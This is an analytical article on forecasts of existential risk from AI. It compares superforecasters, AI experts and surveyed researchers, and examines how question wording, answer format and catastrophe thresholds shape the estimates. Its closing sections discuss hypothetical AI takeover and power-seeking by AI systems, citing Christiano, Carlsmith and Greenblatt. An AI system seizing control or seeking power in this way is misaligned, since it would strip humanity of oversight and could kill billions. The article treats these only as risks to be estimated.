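
| Hazard and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 2% | 3.5% | 6.9% |

The rise in the AI ratios makes sense if later systems would be more powerful and so more capable of killing everyone. But the nuclear ratios rise too, and it is not obvious that a nuclear war in 2090 would be so much more lethal than one in 2029. Part of the pattern may come from how people choose very small numbers. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, and few people have much practice in distinguishing that from one in 100,000.

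Such estimates can depend heavily on the format in which people answer. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites a passage in the full report about a parallel survey of the public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among people used to probabilities. If answering in odds lowered the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by only a factor of ten and left their estimates of catastrophe risk unchanged, the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk would fall from 25 to 2.5 per cent. The nuclear ratios would probably fall as well, so the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is more reliable than any single figure.

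The tournament's scoring provides another check. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for dates after 2030 it rewarded people for correctly predicting what others would forecast. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the median forecasts for AI were 1.82 per cent for catastrophe and 0.088 per cent for extinction. The second figure is 5 per cent of the first. For the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five, the ratio was 8 per cent. These high scorers may have better judgement in general, or they may just know what other superforecasters tend to think.

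AI's ratio is higher than the nuclear one in both groups and at all three dates, so the direction of the difference seems fairly secure even though its size is not. But the catastrophe and extinction questions both leave out some terminal outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship or a takeover that left most people alive, so the ratio doesn't measure how likely AI is to end humanity's prospects without killing people.

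### Which group to believe

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's estimates in four months of argument, despite payments for good arguments. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to figures that commenters on the announcement took from the full report, about 42 per cent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk a high priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end.

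Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses 38 of them and finds that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The experts gave 8.6 per cent. Across four such results, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

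Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so the results don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are more relevant, because their estimate of extinction depended on how soon advanced AI would arrive. In the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had given a median forecast of 0.225 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. When asked in the survey to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, they gave 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200. The experts' figure for 2100 rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Faster progress should therefore raise the superforecasters' estimates, though not by enough to reach the experts'.

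The forum post *Is it so much to ask* takes a harsher view. Its author normally trusts forecasters' combined predictions but finds none of those on existential risk reliable, partly because nobody has good data on whether people who predict well over short periods also do so over long ones.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from a different kind of question, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked it in a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each researcher saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

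| What would cause the outcome | Time limit | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% |

The second version describes one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median answer was twice as high. Researchers who read about a loss of control may have found the disaster easier to imagine, much as unpacking bias would predict. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the survey. In the combined forecast, machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach an even chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although the two achievements are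 nearly the same.

None of these answers shows how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone who gives 9 per cent to extinction and 1 per cent to permanent disempowerment would answer 10 per cent, and so would someone who reverses the two figures. A war started by AI that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered. The question is therefore closer to measuring terminal risk as a whole, including takeovers that people survive, and is useful for that. But people often report the result as a chance of extinction. Even in the 2024 version of the paper, the heading above the results mentions only human extinction.

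Grace, who runs the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15 per cent of the people she invited took part, and the invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the result does not seem to be due to worried researchers being more likely to take part. She accepts that the figures are rough guesses.

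People who choose to attend a debate can give much higher estimates than researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the first question by adding the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges instead of asking for a number. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent and the mean was 50.5 per cent, compared with a mean of 16.2 per cent among Grace's researchers. The Harvard survey also took place more than two years after Grace's, following rapid progress in AI, so the wording explains only part of the difference.

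### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a permanent panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe as 339 experts who make new forecasts every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them again about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. This time they answered separately for a world where AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and one where it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

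| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent by 2100. The institute also calculated the share of this risk that each expert attributed to AI, which avoids the problem with medians. The typical expert's share was about two thirds with rapid progress and about 30 per cent with slow progress.

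The published results contain no figure for extinction. If the 2022 ratios of 18 to 25 per cent still held, the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 would be about 2 per cent with rapid progress and half a per cent with slow progress. This is only an illustration, and the ratio might be higher with rapid progress, since more capable AI could reach everyone more easily.

It is also unclear how to combine the two columns into one forecast. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thought when the panel began that 23 per cent of its members would eventually choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. That is a prediction about the panel members' opinions, not a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute reworded its report after readers pointed this out.

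The same experts considered much smaller disasters likely. They gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters gave 70 per cent. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and faults in critical infrastructure. A headline that experts expect a major AI disaster could therefore be accurate even though the same people think a global catastrophe unlikely.

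In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, including false information, at least a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. If each of the 18 had an independent 10 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 85 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 1 per cent, even with rapid AI progress. The two groups almost certainly used "catastrophic" for events of different sizes.

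Forecasts that look more alike can also use different thresholds. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the 2023 figures were 3.99 per cent for an AI failure that cuts the world's population by more than 10 per cent by 2100, and 1.9 per cent for one that cuts it by more than 95 per cent. The second figure is nearly half the first, a much higher ratio than in the tournament. But losing 95 per cent of today's population would leave about 400 million people, and Rodriguez's work on collapse suggests that so many survivors would be very unlikely to die out within a generation. The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless lists the 1.9 per cent figure beside forecasts of extinction. It also lists an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith beside forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith gave about a 14 per cent chance that by 2070 AI systems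 would seek power in ways that did more than $1 trillion of damage, which need not involve any deaths.

Some recent warnings are about AI taking control and do not predict that everyone will die. In November 2026, for example, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

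His warning still seems hard to reconcile with the panel's forecasts. Suppose that "high" means 20 per cent, and that he still thinks, as he did in 2023, that a takeover has roughly an even chance of killing billions. The chance of a takeover that kills billions would then be about 10 per cent. That is ten times the panel's figure for a catastrophe by 2030 with rapid progress, though some of the deaths might come after 2030. If a quarter of takeovers would cause extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance of extinction would be 5 per cent. Takeovers that didn't kill billions would perhaps kill too few people to count as catastrophes in the tournament. But researchers answering Grace's question would have to include those takeovers if people lost control permanently.
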